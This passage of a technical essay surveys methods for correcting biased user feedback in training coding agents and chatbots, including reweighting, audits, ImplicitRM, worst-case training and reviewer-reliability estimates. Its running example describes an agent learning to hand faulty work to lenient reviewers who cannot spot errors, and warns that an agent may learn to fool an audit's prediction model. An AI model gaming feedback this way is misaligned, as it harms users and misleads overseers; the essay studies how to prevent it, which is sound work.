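$$\sum_g w_g \sum_x \pi(x \mid g)\,p_g(x).$$

Each group now has its own term, and the agent can maximise each term separately. The weight $w_g$ scales its group's whole term, so it doesn't change which behaviour maximises that term. With any positive weights, the agent uses A with careful reviewers and B with lenient ones.

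Lenient users then get faulty work 40% of the time, the same as without any correction. The company's figures would still look good, because the acceptance rate with equal weight per user would be 82.5%, compared with 77.5% for an agent that used A with everyone.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for models that predict outcomes. Suppose a model predicts acceptance from the length of an edit, and the true relationship is a curve. If the model can only fit a straight line, its predictions will be poor for some lengths, and the weights determine which ones. If it can fit the whole curve, the weights stop mattering once there is enough data. The paper cites an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a neural network early in training and then gradually lost their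 effect.

Recommender systems show a similar pattern. Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?* that weighting helped small models most, while large ones often did as well or better without it. Their weights distinguished the items a user had clicked from those they had not, rather than one user from another, so the result is only indirect support.

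Reweighting still has some effect when the agent is unsure of a user's type. Suppose a clue, such as whether the user asks for tests, identifies both types correctly with probability $r$. With equal weight per user, the agent gains by using B with people who look lenient only if $0.25r > 0.75(1-r)$, so the clue must be right more than 75% of the time. With raw logs, a clue slightly better than chance would be enough, and the agent would use B with everyone if the clue's accuracy were below about 57%. Reweighting therefore protects lenient users only until the agent can identify them well, as the therapy chatbot did with its small minority of susceptible users.

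A company could withhold account details from the agent, but the way someone phrases a request still reveals a lot about them. The company also has good reasons to let the agent adapt to its users, since novices and experts may want different explanations.

### Checking a sample of the work

In that example, lenient reviewers reward B for errors they can't see, and no set of weights can fix that. The company can fix it with an audit, in which someone who doesn't know how the user reacted checks the results of randomly chosen tasks, including rejected and abandoned ones.

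In the running example, an audit of work for lenient users would show that they accept B 90% of the time, although it is correct only 60% of the time. They accept A 70% of the time, although it is correct 80% of the time. The company could then subtract 30 points from B's score with these users and add 10 to A's. A would then score higher with both groups, so an agent that recognises lenient users would gain nothing by giving them B.

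Audits are expensive, so a company has to choose which work to audit. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a language model stands in for human annotators from different groups. It directs the limited human effort to the groups for which the model makes the most errors. In the running example, careful reviewers are never wrong, so auditing work done for them would add nothing, and nearly the whole budget should go to work done for lenient users. A real company would first have to audit some work in every group to find out which verdicts it could trust.

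The size of the audit depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. With 100 audited tasks for each behaviour, the gap between 80% and 60% correct is about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. To be equally sure of a gap between 80% and 75%, the company would need about 1,400 tasks for each behaviour. At 15 minutes a task, checking both sets would take 700 hours, far too long to repeat for every version of an agent that changes every five hours. A company could more realistically run one large audit about once a month and compare the current version with a fixed older one. Between audits, it could train a model on the audited tasks to predict whether new work is correct, but it would have to keep auditing because the agent may learn to produce work that the prediction model wrongly scores as correct.

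## Tests of corrections for uneven feedback

Researchers have tested several corrections that cost less than an audit. Most tests used simulated feedback or paid annotators, and only a few used real users' reactions.

### Spreading the data over more users

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a cap on signals per user. The researchers trained reward models on users' follow-up messages in the WildChat conversations. A language model sorted the messages by how satisfied the user seemed, and the researchers kept about 186,000 clear cases. They then compared training sets of the same size, some of which drew on ten times as many users as others, and repeated this at different sizes. At each size, the reward model trained on more users was more accurate at picking the better of two answers.

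This fits the point that one person's hundredth signal adds little information. But more users also bring a wider range of requests, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. It also does not show whether WildChat's heavy users judge differently from other users.

Another correction in the same study had a much larger effect on requests that should be refused. People often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses to help with something harmful. Peng and colleagues used a model to find such complaints and correct about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. On test cases where refusing was right, this raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction was worthwhile on balance, but changing a few hundred labels had large effects on both kinds of request.

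### Working out what silence means

Most responses get no reaction at all, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method, ImplicitRM, for learning from them. It builds on the formula $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, in which a recorded copy requires that the user liked the answer and acted on that opinion. Every response then belongs to one of four groups:

- positive and active: the user liked it and copied it;
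- positive and passive: the user liked it but did nothing;
- negative and active: the user disliked it and would have copied a better answer;
- negative and passive: the user disliked it and would not have copied it anyway.

A copy puts a response in the positive and active group. Silence could mean any of the other three, so ImplicitRM estimates how likely each one is. It trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates $y$, the chance that the user likes a response, and the other estimates $t$, the chance that the user acts on their opinion. If nobody copied the response, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

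$$q = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}.$$

Suppose $y$ is 0.6. If the user asked a factual question and $t$ is 0.9, the chance that they liked the answer, given their silence, is only 13%. If they were chatting and $t$ is 0.1, the chance is still 57%.

Training uses these chances as partial labels. With $q_i = 1$ for every copied response, the network that estimates preference minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[q_i \log y_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-y_i)\big].$$

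The other network has a matching objective, and the method alternates between updating the networks and recalculating the chances.

The paper proves that this objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet, because the logs directly record only the product of $y$ and $t$. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 30% and copy all of those, or like 60% and copy half of those.

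The researchers tested the method on three public datasets with explicit ratings, simulating which satisfied users would act. The table shows $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
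| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Existing methods also achieved most of the improvement over the naive method. Estimating $t$ separately for each response still helped, since holding it fixed lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF result from 0.79 to 0.65. The advantage over the naive method was largest when satisfied users seldom acted. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of them acted and 0.10 when 90% did. Real products are probably nearer the 10% end, given how rarely the Qwen Team found explicit approval in coding conversations.

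A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the better reward model was also safer. It scored 0.926 on a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.838 with the naive method and 0.906 with the best competing method.

None of this corrects for lenient reviewers. ImplicitRM sorts responses rather than people, and it does not measure anyone's expertise. It also treats every instance of a user copying a response as certain approval, and the paper leaves mistaken positive signals, such as misclicks, to future work.

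### When badly served users leave

Silence can also mean that someone has stopped using the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how such departures compound when a company keeps retraining on whoever remains, as a badly served group supplies less and less data. If group $k$ has $N_k$ users and suffers an average loss of $L_k$, then

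$$N_k(\text{next round}) = N_k\,\nu(L_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that level of loss and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

Suppose an agent has a setting between 0 and 1 for how much it explains its work. Novice programmers want 1 and experts want 0. Each group's loss is the square of the difference between the setting and the value the group wants, and a fraction of the group equal to that loss leaves each round. A hundred novices and a hundred experts join every round. The setting that minimises the average loss across users equals the novices' share of all users.

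| Round | Novices | Experts | Setting | Novices who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 600 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 1 | 356 | 604 | 0.37 | 60% |
| 3 | 276 | 651 | 0.30 | 51% |
| 5 | 208 | 747 | 0.22 | 39% |
| 10 | 129 | 1,134 | 0.10 | 19% |

Novices fall from 40% of users to 10%, even though equal numbers of novices and experts join. If the groups had started with exactly 400 users each, the split would have stayed even. But moving just one user to the other group would have started a drift that grew by about a quarter each round.

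If the company instead minimised the loss of whichever group was worse off, it would choose 0.5 every time. Both groups would lose a quarter of their members each round and settle at about 400 members each. But after ten rounds the company would have about 810 users rather than 1,263, so a company that tracked only its total users would have no reason to intervene.

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect the worse-off group without knowing who belonged to it. Their method, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, assumes only a minimum size for the smallest group. It ignores examples whose loss $\ell$ is below a threshold $\eta$ and minimises the average of

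$$\max(0,\ \ell - \eta)^2$$

over the data. With a threshold of 0.4, an example with a loss of 0.3 has no effect on training, and one with a loss of 0.9 has five times the pull of one with a loss of 0.5. In a simulated classification task, ordinary training usually began to fail the minority after about 300 rounds, while worst-case training kept its accuracy at around 80%.

The researchers also tested the method with people. They trained ten simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, five with ordinary training and five with worst-case training, and varied the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Paid participants used one system to help them retype ten tweets in either African-American or standard American English, then rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 sets of answers, which they could use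 to simulate how each group would grow or shrink.

Worst-case training raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of participants who said they would keep using the product from 0.7 to 0.85. The figures for standard English fell only slightly. The results are encouraging, but nobody in the study had a product to leave. The researchers also assigned the dialect, so participants did not necessarily write that way themselves.

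A high loss can also come from bad feedback. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noisy or malicious data can look like a neglected minority, as can feedback from careless reviewers. In the original running example, worst-case training picks the more reliable behaviour A, because the worse-off group rejects 30% of its work, compared with 40% for B. In the variant where lenient reviewers accept A 20% of the time and B 80%, the worse-off group rejects 80% of A's work and 40% of B's. Worst-case training then picks B even if only one user in a thousand is lenient. Ordinary averaging would pick B only if lenient reviewers sent over a quarter of the signals.

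The feedback loop caused by users leaving has a similar weakness. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that people may stay with a speech system because it recognises them correctly, but with a lender because it approves their loans. Users who cannot see faults in code are more like the borrowers, because they stay when the agent pleases them.

### Training for the worst-off group

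Later work applied the same idea to language models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the training loss for group $g$, they look for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

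At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Two groups with equal weights and losses of 0.4 and 0.9 would have weights of 38% and 62% after one step of size 1. The group that the model serves badly therefore gains influence until its loss comes down.

They tested a version of this on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, using opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in that order, the two worst served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting countries by the inverse of their sample size would have reduced its weight.

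The method needs a group label for every example and includes it in the model's prompt. Reweighting should matter least in this situation, because the model can give each country a different answer. The weights probably helped because a small model with little training cannot fit every group well. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant advantage when groups were equally large and equally hard to learn. They suggest a compromise between average and worst-case performance for companies that find the strict version too cautious.

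*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does not use group labels. The method starts with two reward models, assigns each user to the one that better predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. In the paper's test, it had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. However, GPT-4 simulated the users by following fixed instructions, so the groups were much tidier than real ones would be.

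They also showed how poorly a single reward model can predict a minority's choices. With equal numbers of users in both groups, it predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy fell to 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF trains the chatbot at each step for whichever group is currently worse off. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained chatbot beat the original model, averaged over three pairs of groups.

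| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten-to-one data | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Equalizing the numbers alone produced almost two thirds of the minority's gain. The test had only 50 prompts, so MaxMin-RLHF's remaining advantage is uncertain. A company that can already count users equally might get most of the benefit by doing so. Clustering would probably separate careful from lenient reviewers too, but it would not show which group was careful, and MaxMin-RLHF would then train the model to satisfy both.

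Newer methods leave this problem in place. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and instead combines preferences in a later step. *TPO* (2026) adds several levels of worst-case training, aiming to make models more reliable across user populations. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) works with rankings of several answers and helps most when the ranking labels are badly corrupted, especially at the top. But the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, in discussing robust DPO, that preference labels can be systematically wrong and that caution can lower average performance.

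### Estimating how well each reviewer judges

A company could estimate which reviewers are reliable instead of which group is worse off. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a table of error rates for each reviewer, such as how often they call faulty work sound. It starts with a guess at the true labels and uses that guess to estimate the error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

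Suppose half of all changes are faulty. A careful reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether the work is sound or faulty. Two lenient reviewers pass 90% of sound work and 60% of faulty work. If the careful reviewer rejects a change and both lenient ones accept it, the odds that it is sound rather than faulty are

$$(0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9) : (0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6) = 1 : 4.$$

The change is therefore 80% likely to be faulty, although a majority vote would have passed it.

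In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each annotator's reliability, infer which answer was really better, and give more weight in preference training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. One of their datasets had 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, their method raised the win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons about which annotators felt least confident gave 45.2%, about half of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method slightly lowered the win rate on the same test under DPO but raised it under a different training method.

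The method treats 29% of comparisons as ties, instead of 12%, and leaves them out of training. That may remove noise, but it also discards cases where two groups have real and opposite preferences.

Some annotators had very low reliability scores, mainly because they had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. This is a problem for a product whose careful users are also light users. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ability of people who vote on chatbots and excludes anyone with too few votes until they have cast more. In the running example, a careful user sends one signal in the time a lenient user sends four, so requiring at least two signals in that period would exclude every careful user.

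The Dawid and Skene method also needs several people to judge the same item, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, whereas usually one programmer sees each suggestion from a coding agent. *REALM* avoids this requirement by comparing each reviewer with the model in training. If the model gives a label probability $p$, there are $K$ possible labels, and the reviewer's expertise is $\beta$, then the chance of seeing that label is

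$$\beta p + \frac{1-\beta}{K}.$$

Under this formula, a reviewer with low expertise is mostly guessing, so a surprising label from them has little effect on the model. If there are two possible labels and the model gives one a 10% chance of being right, that label has about 30 times as much effect coming from a reviewer with an expertise of 0.9 as from one with an expertise of 0.1.

In one test of REALM on real annotations, crowd workers had labelled Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment. Ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM reached 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for training on the correct labels. The researchers had deliberately combined the best and worst annotators, which gave REALM more to correct than a typical group would. REALM made almost no difference when the labels came from trained annotators of similar quality.

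REALM's estimates of expertise are weakest when there are only two labels, as when users accept or reject a suggestion. In a simulated test with two labels, it estimated the expertise of reviewers who were right 90% of the time at between 0.28 and 0.44, although it still ranked them above the others.

All these methods judge reviewers by how well they agree with each other or with a model. The voting method defines a voter's "ability" as how well their votes match the overall ranking, and it assumes that most voters are responsible. If most reviewers miss the same hidden fault, they will agree with each other, and the one who catches it will look unreliable.

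REALM's simulations include a partial exception. In the same two-choice test, two of the three reviewers were wrong 90% of the time. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training, 76% with REALM and 78% when trained on correct answers. Presumably the model already leaned towards the right answers, which let it learn from the one good reviewer rather than the other two. A coding model that can already detect the leap-year fault might do the same, but it would not have this advantage with faults it cannot detect.

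### Choosing between the corrections

Work on coding agents has mostly weighted signals rather than users. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) gives a reward of 0.35 when a developer accepts something and 1.00 for a verified fix, so it takes three unverified acceptances to outweigh one verified fix. It subtracts 0.60 for a rejection and 1.00 for a false positive. Its values for acceptance and rejection would raise the threshold for showing a suggestion in Cursor Tab's simplified choice from 25% to 63%. These default values, set by the designers, are the same for careful and lenient reviewers.

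Researchers have used live usage data from other products to correct for differences in how often people see each item. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) uses three months of clicks, likes and dislikes, and adjusts for smartphones getting far more exposure than niche products such as ceremonial items. A coding company could similarly adjust for common and rare programming languages, but it would still not know whose acceptances to trust.

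| Correction | What it must know about users | Needs true outcomes? | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading data over more users | Account numbers | No | Whose signals count |
| ImplicitRM | Nothing | No | Approval that leaves no signal |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' worst-case training | A minimum size for the smallest group | No | Whose signals count |
| Group robust preference optimisation | Group labels | No | Whose signals count |
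| MaxMin-RLHF | Account numbers and the number of groups | No | Whose signals count |
| Dawid and Skene; Huang and colleagues | Reviewers' identities, with several reviewers per item | No | How well each person judges |
| REALM | Reviewers' identities | No | How well each person judges |
| Higher rewards for verified fixes | Nothing | Yes | How much each kind of signal counts |

According to *The Verification Horizon*, coding agents still use user feedback largely passively and offline, from historical logs. Cursor's live training is an exception, but Cursor has not reported trying any of the corrections that distinguish between users. No published study appears to have tested such a correction on a coding agent's logs and checked whether the code improved.

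Such a test would matter because one correction can increase a user's influence while another reduces it. Suppose one programmer keeps rejecting changes that everyone else accepts. Worst-case training gives this programmer more influence because the agent serves them badly, while a reliability estimate gives them less because they disagree with the others. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns a weight for each example according to whether it helps training, and tends to reduce the weight of outliers, so it might also discount the programmer's rejections. Giving the programmer more influence is justified if they are catching real faults. If they just dislike the agent's formatting, it would make the feedback a worse measure of quality, though a company might still want to accommodate them. The company could check by auditing a few dozen of the disputed changes.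 A random sample would have to be much larger to contain as many disagreements.
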